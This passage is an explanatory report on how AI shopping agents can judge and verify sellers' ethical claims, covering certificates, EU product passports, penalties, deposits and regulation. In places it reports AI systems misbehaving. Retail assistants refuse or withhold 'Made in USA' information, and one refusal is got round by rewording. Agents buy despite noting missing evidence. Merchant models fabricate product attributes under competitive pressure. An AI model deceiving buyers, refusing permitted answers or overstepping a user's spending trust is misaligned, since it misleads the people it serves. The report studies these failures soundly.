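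Developers often tell a model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four current models. The models saw three reports from each of two sources and were told how the reports depended on each other. When the errors in each source's reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly and became less accurate, because the rule discards useful evidence. Their loss of accuracy almost exactly matched the error that the rule itself produces, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly correct. Claude Haiku 5.5 also lost accuracy when the reports were independent, but it gained accuracy when they were copies. Developers therefore need to test the instruction on the model they use.

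A shopping agent rarely knows how correlated a product's labels are, but it can look for the document behind each one. Three labels that cite the same audit should count as one. Two audits by different firms deserve more weight than one audit, but less than two independent audits if both firms read the same payroll records.

### When the claim is missing

A listing that doesn't mention wages may come from a factory that was never audited or from one that failed an audit and didn't disclose it. The more common audits are, the more likely the second explanation is. Suppose the strict auditor visits half of all factories, and those that fail hide the result. Then 20% of the factories that don't mention wages comply. If the auditor visits only 10% of factories, that share is 28%, barely below the 30% for all factories. If it visits 90%, the share is only 7%. If the product feed has no field for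 wages, an agent can't infer anything from the omission.

Human buyers make a similar inference in at least some markets. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) reports an experiment in which two sellers could each disclose a certificate. When neither did, buyers bought lower-quality goods less often than in a market without certificates, while purchases of higher-quality goods changed little. In the disclosure experiment by Jin and colleagues, however, people trusted silent senders too much.

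When an agent has no answer, it should also record why. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan et al., 2026) rates whether a merchant's website settles each of a buyer's criteria, such as the return terms, and labels each criterion determinate, indeterminate or unknown. In its pilot, three merchants refused the benchmark's declared profiles at their offer pages, so a claim can also be missing because the merchant blocked the agent.

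A seller gains by hiding a bad result whenever an agent treats a missing value as better than a bad one. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) give the example of a college that accepts either of two admission tests. An applicant who did badly on the first test and well on the second can submit only the second score, and the college can't distinguish that applicant from someone who took only one test. They call a rule truthful if leaving something out never improves the result. One of their methods gives each reported field zero or more points and each blank field zero, so leaving a field blank can't raise the total.

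With the strict auditor and half of factories audited, a factory that reports nothing has a 20% chance of complying, and one that admits failing its audit has a 3% chance. An agent that ranks factories by these accurate figures rewards them for hiding failed audits. To remove that reward, the agent would have to rank factories that admit failing no lower than those that report nothing, which would make it less accurate about the ones that admit failing. It can avoid this trade-off by getting audit results directly from the auditor or a registry.

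### Cutoffs and graded scores

Some agents may turn a value into a filter, such as "show only shirts with an ethics score of at least 60". Sellers just below 60 then have an incentive to get their score up to the cutoff, the same incentive that made refrigerators cluster at the ENERGY STAR threshold. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds that a decision-maker who has to use a cutoff on a gameable score should never set it below the true standard and may need to set it higher, even though a higher cutoff can shut out honest sellers.

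*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines incentives to misreport when a platform selects the AI agents with the highest reports. For agents just below the cutoff that could cross it by misreporting, doing so was profitable in every case under selection alone. That fell to 28% of cases when the platform also applied a penalty based on the squared error of each agent's reported probability. But the platform must later learn the true outcome to apply this penalty, and a shopping agent usually can't learn whether a seller's wage claims were true.

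A graded score doesn't completely remove the cutoff either, because the agent still buys only one shirt. But converting claims to dollars limits how much a claim can affect the choice. If a lenient auditor's pass adds $0.19, the seller gains a sale from it only when its shirt is otherwise within $0.19 of the best alternative. With a filter for "audited" shirts, the same pass could win the seller a sale over a competitor whose shirt was $10 cheaper. When two shirts are nearly tied, the agent can also show both to the user, so that a weak claim doesn't decide the purchase.

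### Honest producers who can't afford proof

Discounting unverified claims hurts honest producers who have no certificate. A small workshop may treat its workers better than any competitor and still lose the sale because an audit is too expensive for it. Even at $2,000, the lowest audit price that factory owners in Bangladesh report, a workshop that sells 500 shirts a year would pay $4 a shirt, while a factory that sells 500,000 would pay less than half a cent. If a strict auditor's pass is worth $1.85 to each buyer, a producer has to sell at least 1,082 shirts to recover the $2,000.

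If the agent believed every seller, this workshop would not benefit for long, because dishonest sellers can copy its words for free. But the agent can avoid treating a missing certificate as a failed audit. Where few small workshops have audits, a missing one should leave the agent's estimate close to the base rate. The agent can also accept evidence that costs less than an audit. A workshop that sews everything itself can give its address and say exactly who does the work. These details are easy to provide if the claim is true, and others can check them.

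Buyers could also share the cost of proof. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes a market in which buyers' agents make small payments to unlock verified facts about a product. In its scenario, an agent spends £3 to £5 before a purchase. That may be reasonable before someone test-drives a car, but it is far too much for a $40 shirt. If 4,000 agents each paid 50 cents to read the same report, they would cover a $2,000 audit, but a workshop with 500 sales a year may never attract that many readers. Some honest producers will therefore still lose sales. The agent should at least tell the user that the workshop's claim is unverified, since a user who likes to support small producers may buy from the workshop anyway.

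Relying on base rates can also be unfair to honest producers. *OptAgent* (2025) describes a shopper simulated by a language model that rated a product lower on the grounds that its Chinese origin might conflict with the customer's preference for ethical sourcing. The researchers treated this as bias and stopped giving the shopper a persona.

When audits are weak, even an accurate base rate can leave a good factory ranked low because of its country. Suppose 20% of factories comply in one country and 40% in another. A pass from a lenient auditor raises a factory's chance of compliance to 23% in the first country and 44% in the second, so a factory in the first still ranks below an unaudited one in the second, however well it treats its workers. A pass from a strict auditor raises the chances to 54% and 76%. A factory in the first country that passes then ranks above an unaudited one in the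 second, though still below one that passed the same audit. Better audits reduce this unfairness because the agent can rely more on the factory's own record.

### Secret and random rules

If sellers learn how much weight an agent gives each claim, they know which claims to inflate. The developer could keep the weights secret or change them at random. But a user who asks why the agent chose a shirt should get a true answer, and a full answer reveals much about the weights. Sellers can also use a script to test different versions of a listing, which makes the weights hard to keep secret.

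In theory, the benefit of secrecy is uncertain. Ball notes that secrecy may improve accuracy if it makes all sellers game less. But if sellers guess differently about the rule, they will distort their claims differently, and those differences make claims hard to interpret. Ball also proves that randomizing the weights doesn't improve accuracy in the model, where sellers care only about their average result. Random weights might deter sellers who dislike risk, and Frankel and Kartik cite work by Braverman and Garg in which randomness improves yes-or-no decisions.

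A field experiment in Kenya suggests that a system can disclose its decision rules without losing much accuracy. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018) describes a smartphone app that guessed people's characteristics from how they used their phones. It offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if, for example, it guessed that they had a high income. The researchers had first paid people to change particular phone habits to see which were easy to fake. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming. The researchers then designed their prediction rules to account for these differences.

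Revealing the rule reduced accuracy by 17% on average for standard predictions, but by only 6% for manipulation-aware ones. The researchers estimate that the loss from moving from secret to public rules would be less than 8% once everyone had adapted. Professional sellers have more money and time to game a rule than these participants did, so the loss in shopping could be higher. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can prepare a rule for disclosure by measuring which claims are easy to manipulate. The agent can also explain its weights while keeping its choice of which claims to check unpredictable.

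### Should an agent ignore values?

The simplest way to avoid rewarding false claims is to choose only by price and fit. In the gaming model, ignoring reports gives the same error as taking them at face value. If gaming skill varies twice as much between sellers, taking reports at face value gives four times the error. An agent that does so can therefore serve its user worse than one that ignores values.

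But an agent that discounts claims sensibly does better than both. At a weight of 0.59, its error is less than a third of the error from ignoring the reports. Ignoring values also removes the reward for honest factories, including those whose claims a strict auditor has confirmed. A user who asked for fair labor would get a product from a factory with a 30% chance of complying, even though a factory with a 67% chance was available.

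An agent has much more reason to ignore a claim when only a lenient auditor supports it, because a pass then raises the chance that the claim is true only from 30% to 34%. If the shirt costs $3 more than a similar one, the agent should buy the cheaper shirt and tell the user that it found no good evidence about wages for either. It can still give full weight to the same user's preference for a repairable phone when a published teardown supports the repairability claim.

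## How can an agent check a claim before buying?

An agent can check some claims in minutes by looking up the document behind them. A certificate has an issuer, a holder, a scope and an expiry date, and the seller can't change the issuer's record of these details. The lookup may show that a genuine certificate covers much less than the listing suggests.

### Checking one shirt

Suppose a user wants a shirt sewn by fairly paid workers. The listing for a $40 shirt reads "GOTS-certified organic cotton, ethically made", and the seller has attached a certificate as a PDF. The agent could proceed like this:

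1. Restate the claim so that evidence could prove it wrong. "GOTS-certified organic cotton" is already specific. "Ethically made" is not, so the agent replaces it with the user's real question, whether the factory that sewed this shirt paid a living wage by some named benchmark.
2. Find out who vouches for each claim. The PDF names a certification body for the cotton. Only the seller vouches for the wages.
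3. Look up the certificate at its issuer. The agent should find the issuer's database itself instead of following a link in the listing, because a seller can set up a fake website as easily as GAO's investigators did.
4. Compare the record with the product. The certificate is valid until March 2027, but its holder is a spinning mill in India, and the listing says the shirt was sewn in Bangladesh. GOTS requires certification at every processing stage, so the mill's certificate supports a claim about the yarn and doesn't justify the label on the shirt.
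5. Look for evidence against the claim. The agent reads the rest of the listing, then searches regulators' decisions, court records, union reports and news for the brand and the factory. It finds nothing, but the listing doesn't name the sewing factory, so this search was weak.
6. Buy, ask the user or decline. Here the agent should report that it found support for organic yarn and none for fair wages, mention that a similar shirt costs $3 less, and ask.

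Even a perfect match in step 4 would not show that this shirt came from the certified stock. The organic grain dealer Randy Constant had a valid certificate for some of his fields and sold other grain under it. In textiles, a scope certificate shows that a company may make certified goods, while a transaction certificate covers a particular shipment. Shoppers rarely see transaction certificates, but an agent can ask the seller for one.

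Current models make mistakes in this kind of work. In the simulated market that Fan and colleagues built, GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of full marks on 63 of 200 tasks, and evidence errors were the largest source of lost credit in 28 of those 63. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, they were the largest source in 39 of 70 imperfect tasks. The final outcome can also hide mistakes. Across ten models, 99 of the 861 imperfect runs left the market in a state that a flawless run also produced. A user who sees only that a suitable shirt arrived can't tell whether the agent checked anything, so the agent should save the pages it relied on and the date it read them.

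### What a digital signature proves

A certifier can also issue a digitally signed credential, which the agent can check without searching a database. The certifier runs the credential's text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. It then uses a private key, known only to itself, to compute a signature from that string. The agent recomputes the hash and uses the certifier's public key to test whether the signature fits. If someone has changed the expiry year from 2025 to 2027, the hash changes and the test fails.

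A valid signature proves that the holder of the key made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. Suppose sellers attach 100 certificates to their listings. Ten are forgeries with false claims, and 18 of the 90 genuine ones rest on audits that missed violations, so 72% of the certificates are accurate. Checking signatures removes the forgeries and raises that share to 72 of 90, or 80%, but the 18 certificates based on faulty audits still pass.

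The agent also has to confirm that the key belongs to the certifier, that the certifier hasn't withdrawn the credential, and that the credential covers the product on sale. A counterfeiter can copy a genuine QR code onto a fake shirt, and the signature behind it will still be valid. If the brand itself signs the words "ethically made", the agent learns nothing new about the factory, only that the brand, not a reseller, made the claim. Knowing this helps if someone later wants to hold the brand to the claim.

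### What EU product passports will add

The EU is building a common system of digital product passports, which hold data about a product, such as its materials and repair instructions, that buyers can open through a QR code or a link. According to the European Commission's *Digital Product Passport* (2026), the company or its service provider stores the data, and a central registry records where to find it. Online marketplaces will have to make the passport easy to open from the product page, so an agent could read it before buying.

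The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1778* (2026) sets the registry's rules. A company must prove its identity electronically, for example with a seal from an approved provider, and repeat this at least every three years. The registry then automatically checks that the passport has the required structure and applies at the right level, which can be a model, a batch or a single item. National authorities remain responsible for judging whether the data are true, and the regulation states that passing the automatic checks does not prove compliance. A company can download a proof of registration, which shows only that the passport is in the registry.

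A passport's level affects what an agent can check. A passport for a whole model works well for a phone's design, but one for a whole model of shirt could hide that two factories with different working conditions sewed the shirts.

No general rule requires independent certification of the data either, although the rules for a particular product may require it for some items. The blank fields in the EU's energy-label registry show how little a registry may contain if nobody enforces its rules.

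| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 20, 2026 | The registry opens |
| February 18, 2027 | Passports become mandatory for certain batteries, including those for electric cars, e-bikes and home energy storage |
| 2026 | Planned rules for iron and steel |
| 2027 | Planned rules for tires, aluminum and, in the last quarter, textiles |
| 2028 | Planned rules for furniture |
| 2029 | Planned rules for mattresses and information technology products |

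The first two dates come from the European Commission's *Batteries*. The others are target dates for adopting rules, which will set their own deadlines and may not require a passport. Shirts don't need a passport yet and are unlikely to need one before 2028. The phone's battery isn't in the first group either.

The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for new battery rules starting February 2027* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidance for battery passports covers 71 data points. For clothing, the European Commission's *Textile Apparel and the Digital Product Passport (DPP)* lists fiber composition, origin and repair information as possible passport contents, but not wages. A textile passport could therefore let an agent check what a shirt is made of, but not whether it was "ethically made". Six of the eight technical standards for passports were ready in July 2026, but CDX's *EU Digital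 Product Passport* (2026) reports that those for security and authentication were still drafts.

### Evidence from the product itself

Physical tests can check a record against the goods. Cotton plants take up isotopes (variants of an element that differ in weight) in proportions that depend on local rainfall and soil. A laboratory can compare the proportions in a shirt's fibers with those in reference samples from known growing regions. The result depends on how good the reference collection is, and yarn blended from several regions may not match any of the samples.

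DNA tests can distinguish cotton species, so they can reveal when ordinary cotton is sold as a more expensive long-fibered kind. But bleaching and dyeing damage DNA, so a finished shirt is harder to test than raw fiber.

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false flags if the problem is rare. Suppose a test flags 90% of shirts containing cotton from a region the user wants to avoid, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 20% of shirts contain such cotton, the test flags 220 of every 1,000, and 180 of those flags (82%) are correct. Only 20 of the 780 shirts it clears contain the cotton. But if only 1% of shirts contain it, about 85% of the flags are wrong, so a shared service should repeat the test before it accuses a seller.

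Satellite images can show whether someone cleared a forest to plant a field, or whether a factory exists at the stated address. The EU's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and the images are free. Their 10-meter resolution can reveal a new clearing, but the images can't show what happens inside a factory. The agent also needs the right coordinates, and often only the seller can supply them.

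For the phone, the best physical evidence is a teardown, which requires one phone and a few hours of a technician's time. A laboratory test of a shirt usually costs more than the shirt and destroys the sample, and the result may not apply to the next batch. In both cases the tester should buy the sample anonymously, because a seller who knows about the test can send a better one. Testing the fabric can't show what workers were paid, so for wage claims the agent still depends on audits, back-checks and workers' accounts.

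### When a check is worth its cost

A check is useful only if it could change what the agent buys. Suppose the user would pay $5 extra for certainty that a shirt's factory paid a living wage. A seller makes this claim about a shirt that costs $2 more than a similar one from a factory known not to pay a living wage. If the claim has a 50% chance of being true, it is worth $2.50 to the user, so the agent should buy the more expensive shirt even without a check. This leaves the user $0.50 better off on average.

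With a perfect check, the agent would buy the shirt only if the claim was true. The user would then gain $3 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $1.50 on average. The check is therefore worth $1. In general, if p is the chance that the claim is true, b the value of certainty and d the extra price, with b greater than d, a perfect check is worth

p(b − d) − max(0, pb − d)

| Chance that the claim is true | Choice without a check | Average gain without a check | Average gain with a perfect check | Value of the check |
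|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cheaper shirt | $0 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| 40% | Either | $0 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| 50% | Shirt with the claim | $0.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| 70% | Shirt with the claim | $1.50 | $2.10 | $0.60 |
| 95% | Shirt with the claim | $2.75 | $2.85 | $0.10 |

The check is most valuable at 40%, where the agent has no reason to prefer either shirt. Real checks are worth less because they miss some false claims. If a certificate lookup confirms every true claim but also lets 40% of false ones through, its value in the 50% case falls from $1 to $0.60. A check worth $0.60 still justifies spending a few cents on computing, but not the cost of calling the factory.

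Agents can afford more thorough checks if they share the cost. A $300 laboratory test is too expensive for one shirt, but it costs 3,000 buyers of the same batch only 10 cents each. Sharing also avoids duplicate searches. If 3,000 agents each spend 5 cents searching the same court records for the same factory, they spend $150 on what a shared service could learn for 5 cents. The service could spend the savings on evidence that no single agent would pay for, such as interviews with workers. But a mistake by the service would mislead all 3,000 buyers, so it should publish its evidence and let sellers contest it.

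A marketplace also knows who the seller is, can compare all of the seller's listings, and can demand invoices or certificates before allowing a claim. But it earns money when the product sells, so it may not warn shoppers even when it can easily check a claim.

### What Amazon's and Walmart's assistants left out

In *Made in America, Hidden by AI*, Meyer and Harris (2026), of Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, examined Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky. They looked for listings that advertised a product as "Made in USA" but listed its origin as another country or just "imported". Both assistants could detect and flag such contradictions. Meyer and Harris concluded that false claims appear to be common on both platforms.

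*Walmart and Amazon's AI Chatbots Can Spot 'Made in USA' Fraud* (Adams, 2026), an article for a group that promotes American manufacturing, reports that researchers found dozens of mislabeled products and that their time was the limiting factor. This doesn't show how common mislabeling is, because the researchers were looking for bad listings. When a product's title and origin field contradict each other, the contradiction also doesn't show which one is wrong. The title can be false even for goods assembled in the US, because the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, allows an unqualified "Made in USA" claim only if "all or virtually all" of the product is made there. Or someone may have filled in the origin field carelessly. An agent that finds a contradiction has good reason to stop and ask, but not to accuse the seller of fraud.

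Whether shoppers got an answer depended on their wording. Baratta (2026) describes a search in which Alexa said it had no access to information about fly-fishing reels "Made in the USA", but listed some when the request said "in USA". It also answered equivalent questions about products "Made in China". The Wall Street Journal Leadership Institute reproduced the result for American goods, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Sparky at first refused to judge the "Made in USA" claims in a shopping cart, but after the request was reworded, it ranked the same products from high to low confidence.

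Meyer and Harris see a business decision behind these refusals, citing the assistants' own explanations. Alexa described its different answers about American and Chinese goods as a choice to protect Amazon's overseas sellers. Sparky attributed the failure to flag false claims to "a business calculation, not a legal justification".

These explanations are weak evidence. A language model can produce a plausible motive for its owner whether or not it is real, especially if the question hints at one. Nothing suggests that either assistant had access to the companies' internal decisions. In its chat with the Journal's institute, Sparky gave a different reason and called such refusals "overly cautious". Amazon denies that it intentionally withholds information about where products come from.

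The different treatment of "Made in USA" and "Made in China" is better evidence, because it suggests that someone set a rule for "Made in USA". But it doesn't show why. Amazon might want to protect foreign sellers, or it might fear repeating false claims after the FTC warned both companies about them in July 2025. Internal documents or testimony could clarify the motive. In September 2026 the Alliance for American Manufacturing, which published Adams's article, asked the FTC to investigate.

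A user's own agent can compare a product's title with its origin field if it can open the page. Marketplaces partly control that access. PPC Land reports that Amazon has required AI agents to identify themselves since March 2026, and that a federal court that month blocked the shopping agent of the AI company Perplexity from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts.

### When to buy, ask or decline

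After the check, the agent must decide whether the evidence justifies spending the user's money without asking. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested 16 models on this decision. Each scenario described a shopper with a recurring concern, such as whether clothes fit, and a product that might suit them. The researchers then changed one fact at a time, such as the price, the return policy or the evidence about the shopper's concern. Fifteen people took the shopper's role and decided whether the agent should leave the product alone, ask first or buy automatically.

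The models held off on buying when given cautious instructions. Under the most permissive instruction, to just buy the best match, they bought clothes in about 40% of the cases where the evidence on the shopper's concern was missing or contradictory. In 60% of purchases on weak evidence, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting but bought anyway. People were much stricter. Even when every fact favored the purchase, they did not allow the agent to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers.

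Shimizu and colleagues then added a second, cheaper model that reviewed each purchase before it went through. It read the product information, judged whether that information resolved the shopper's concern, and replaced the purchase with a question if it didn't. This stopped every purchase that any of the 16 models tried to make on weak evidence. With the most permissive instruction, it asked 181 questions, compared with 657 under a policy of always asking. The check would probably work less well in real shops, because the researchers had removed the evidence themselves and the gaps were easy to spot.

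The experiment also didn't include ethical claims or test whether the reviewer could detect false information. A reviewer that reads only the listing would approve a claim like "Sewn in a factory that pays a living wage" because it addresses the user's exact concern. For credence attributes, the reviewer should count only evidence that the seller doesn't control.

With that change, the agent could buy the shirt automatically if the user has allowed such purchases and current, independent evidence about the factory supports the specific claim. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the agent should decline and look for another shirt. Most cases will fall between these two, and the right choice will depend on the user. The 15 people often disagreed, but a simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted with a median accuracy of 79% whether that person would allow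 an automatic purchase. For the one person who judged every case, answers about clothes poorly predicted answers about hotels, so an agent that can predict when its user would allow it to buy a phone may still have to ask about a shirt.

Written rules also help. Shimizu and colleagues gave each model a short list of conditions derived from one person's answers. In cases where the person had not allowed automatic buying, the list cut GPT-5-mini's rate of automatic purchases from 74% to 20%. A user could tell the agent never to buy clothes automatically unless a source other than the seller supports the wage claim.

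When the agent does ask the user, it should include what it found. "Buy this ethically made shirt for $40?" only repeats the seller's claim. The user can make an informed decision if the agent says that the certificate covers the yarn, that it found no evidence about wages at the sewing factory, and that a similar shirt costs $37.

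## What makes a false claim cost more than it earns?

A seller has no financial reason to lie once the expected loss from exposure exceeds the profit from the extra sales. Marketplaces can raise that loss by lowering a dishonest seller's rating or making sellers stake money on their claims, and governments can raise it with fines, but these penalties depend on someone discovering the lie.

### AI merchants told to be honest

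*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do when they compete as merchants. Each model saw some of a real product's true attributes, along with competitors' listings, and then wrote its own listing. An added attribute counted as a fabrication if the product's full record didn't support it.

The models were instructed to include an attribute only if the product had it, but under competitive pressure, fabrication rates were still 63 to 80%. None of six wordings of the honesty rule, including a polite request, an ethical appeal and a checklist, worked reliably across the models. The most effective was a warning that false claims lead to complaints and penalties. When the models were told to beat their competitors, this warning reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemma 3 27B and Llama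 3.3 70B stayed at 81% and 72%.

These rates depend heavily on the prompts used to create the pressure, and fabrication was negligible when a product differed clearly from its competitors. One prompt made beating competitors on attractiveness the model's only objective. Another required it to match its competitors' attributes and ignore "generic disclaimers", which a model could interpret as including the honesty rule. The experiment therefore shows how four older models resolved conflicting orders, not how often a merchant model makes false claims when its owner wants it to be honest. But a seller who wants false claims can easily write such orders and then blame the software.

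### A penalty based on complaints

Yang and colleagues then designed a penalty for a marketplace that can't check claims and sees only complaints. Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which buyers see as zero to five stars, and a better reputation brings more sales. After each round, the marketplace reduces the reputation by

P = c(1 + λr) max(0, D − τ)

where D is the share of buyers who complain and τ is an allowance for mistaken complaints. The constant c sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ makes it harsher for sellers with a better reputation. Reputation also recovers gradually over time.

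The researchers set τ, the allowance for complaints, to about 0.075 and λ to about 3.6. Suppose c is 0.5 and 17.5% of buyers complain about a four-star seller (r = 0.8). The penalty is 0.5 × (1 + 3.6 × 0.8) × (0.175 − 0.075) = 0.194, or about one star. A two-star seller with the same complaint rate would lose 0.6 stars. An honest seller who gets mistaken complaints from 5% of buyers loses nothing, because that rate is below the allowance.

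Trusted sellers face a harsher penalty because buyers scrutinize them less. A λ of 3.6 is the right correction for this if misled customers of a seller with no reputation complain 4.6 times as often as those of a fully trusted seller. The marketplace can't learn this ratio from the complaints, so the researchers had to assume it.

In the simulation, honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91% under a flat penalty with no allowance and 89% under the formula without its allowance. The full formula also did best with all four models on a combined measure of misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales.

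Part of the benefit to buyers came from lower sales for dishonest merchants. The penalty alone hardly changed what merchants wrote. They became more honest only when, after their reputation fell, the software added a note to their prompts that their last change had hurt them and that they should reverse it. When this note stayed in the prompt, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

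The simulation compared penalties using merchants whose prompts included the note. A marketplace usually can't edit a seller's private prompt, and a dishonest seller would leave the note out, so buyers in a real market might benefit less than the simulation suggests.

### Buyers who don't know they were misled

The penalty depends on some misled buyers complaining. It is reasonable to expect complaints about a jacket that the seller falsely calls waterproof, because the buyer will find out in the rain. But a buyer who pays extra for a "living wage" shirt can't tell from wearing it whether the workers who made it earned a living wage.

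Suppose the shirt seller from the earlier example makes that claim falsely and sells 1,800 shirts. If 5% of buyers complain about other things, such as the fit, there are 90 complaints. The allowance of 7.5% covers 135, so the penalty is zero. Even if a newspaper exposed the factory and prompted 40 more buyers to complain, the seller's reputation would not fall. Lowering the allowance doesn't help, because an honest seller gets the same 90 complaints.

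Yang and colleagues found this limit in their own stress test. They calculated what share of buyers a perfectly informed liar could mislead while keeping complaints exactly at the allowance. The share was 2.3% in the basic setup and rose to 8.8% when only 30% of misled buyers complained. The penalty stopped working when misled buyers complained hardly more often than satisfied ones. The researchers conclude that the marketplace then needs a better complaint signal.

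For wages, that signal could come from workers. D could be the share of a factory's workers who report underpayment to an independent hotline, or the share of back-checks that contradict the payroll. The formula would stay the same, but τ would need a new value. But frightened workers may stay silent, so a low D would be weak evidence that a factory pays properly.

### Staking money on a claim

A marketplace can also ask sellers to back a claim with a deposit. Lei and colleagues simulated a market in which sellers could attach a bonded warrant to a listing by depositing $8 on the claim that the product was high-quality. A buyer who received a low-quality product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and receive the $8. An honest seller got the deposit back. Challenging is worthwhile for a buyer who thinks the claim has more than a 1 in 8 chance of being false.

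In theory, deposits and challenges could end deception. If buyers reject claims of high quality that lack a deposit and challenge every false one, only honest sellers will stake money. Without deposits, careful buyers would reject all claims of high quality, and only low-quality goods would sell, much as in Akerlof's market for used cars. The results for GPT-4o agents fell between these extremes. The table shows averages over five runs.

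| Result per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality goods sold as high-quality | 46 (13%) | 14 (3%) |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total benefit | $776 | $1,485 |

With warrants, too, the seller agents were more honest than their incentives gave them reason to be. Buyers still bought every product on offer, with or without a warrant, so a seller could have left the warrant off its false listings and kept the full profit from lying. Few sellers did this, but a more capable or more ruthless one might.

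The researchers also put sellers under financial pressure through messages in their shared channel. After a message about higher platform fees, deceptive sales averaged 7.4 without warrants and zero with them. After a message about a loan payment due within a week, they averaged 9.6 without warrants and 1.0 with them. Warrants made little difference after a message about competitors' price cuts, when deceptive sales averaged 9.8 without them and 8.0 with them. With only five runs per condition, that last gap could easily be due to chance.

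Deposits have an advantage over ratings because a seller can escape a bad rating by opening a new account, but can't recover a lost deposit that way. In the market without warrants, sellers escaped bad ratings this way about 11 times per run.

But buyers in this simulation learned the true quality of every product after paying, and every justified challenge succeeded. For a wage claim, the chance of a successful challenge may be tiny. If paying a living wage adds $2 to the cost of a $40 shirt and that chance is 2%, the deposit must exceed $2 / 0.02 = $100 to make lying unprofitable. The marketplace would also have to hold the deposit until evidence could emerge. At 8% interest, tying up $100 for three years costs about $26, so an honest factory would pay far more for the deposit than for the living wage.

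Making successful challenges more likely would be cheaper. The marketplace could let unions and labor groups, as well as buyers, challenge claims. A deposit of $8 on each of 1,800 shirts would give a successful challenger $14,400, enough to pay for some interviews with workers. If this raised the chance of a successful challenge to 30%, a deposit of $7 per shirt would be enough to make the false claim unprofitable. Whoever judges the evidence would still need the same independence from the seller as an auditor does.

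### Verifiability, reputation and liability in simulated markets

Laws can require sellers to disclose what they did or make them responsible for the result. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* compared these approaches in markets where four sellers and four customers all ran on GPT-5.1. Each customer had either a big problem or a small one. An expensive treatment fixed either, and a cheap one fixed only the small problem. Only the seller knew which treatment the customer needed.

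Under a verifiability rule, customers could see which treatment they had received, so sellers couldn't charge for the expensive one and provide the cheap one. Under a liability rule, sellers had to solve the customer's problem. With no rule and only one round of trading, customers avoided all sellers except those instructed to maximize the combined payoff of customer and seller. With liability, every customer entered the market, although many sellers still overcharged. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) found the same pattern with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose agents made no trades without liability.

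The software prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved, so the result shows what liability could achieve with perfect enforcement. No court can enforce liability that well for claims about factory wages.

Verifiability made much less difference for the AI agents than for people. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers entered the market even without liability. The table compares the share of possible gains achieved in this market with the share achieved in an earlier experiment that used the same rules with people. The AI sellers here had no instructions about whose interests to serve.

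| Rules | People | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 47% |
| Reputation | 14% | 78% |
| Verifiability | 34% | 9% |
| Verifiability and reputation | 46% | 50% |

Verifiability helps only if customers prefer sellers who earn the same profit on both treatments and so have no reason to recommend the wrong one. But the AI customers ignored profit margins, and sellers chose the cheap treatment for nearly every big problem. A certificate proving which factory sewed a shirt could fail in the same way, because the agent still has to consider whether that factory had a reason to underpay its workers.

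The effect of reputation depended on the sellers' instructions. With default sellers, customers earned more when they could recognize a seller who had cheated them. When sellers were told to maximize their own profit, customers' total earnings fell from $160 to $55 because customers kept returning to sellers who lost them money. Customers saw only their own history with each seller, so the study doesn't show what public ratings would have done.

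### EU rules since September 2026

Directive 2024/825 has applied in the EU since September 27, 2026. *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force* (Segal, 2026) reports that it bans unproven generic claims such as "environmentally friendly", claims of climate neutrality that rely on carbon offsets, and presenting goods as repairable when they are not. Sellers may display a sustainability label only if it comes from a public authority or is based on an official certification scheme. This rule could remove many existing labels. *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a statement from EEB, a network of environmental groups, cites a finding that almost half of the EU's 230 ecolabels have weak or no verification.

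Under the directive, falsely claiming that the phone is repairable is illegal in itself. For the shirt, the ban on generic claims doesn't apply to the words "ethically made", because it covers only environmental claims. But the label rule also covers social characteristics, so a seller can't turn those words into a badge without a certification scheme behind it. A false statement about wages also breaks the EU's general ban on misleading consumers, which now explicitly covers a product's social characteristics.

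None of these rules requires anyone to check a claim before a seller publishes it. The proposed Green Claims Directive would have required this for environmental claims. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, companies would have had to base a claim on recognized scientific evidence and have an accredited independent body verify it before use. National governments wanted a simpler procedure for less complex claims. The Commission announced in June 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal, but still listed it as pending four months later.

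In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) proposed withdrawing bills that had failed to win enough support. WKÖ (2026), Austria's chamber of commerce, welcomed the withdrawal of the green claims proposal, saying the proposal would have caused retailers enormous extra work.

Gros (2026) points out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies are not allowed to make unfounded claims but have no clear way to prove true ones. Careful companies may drop true claims as a result, while careless ones keep making unfounded claims until an authority notices. An agent can't assume that a specific claim in a European listing is true just because the law forbids false ones.

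### British and American enforcement

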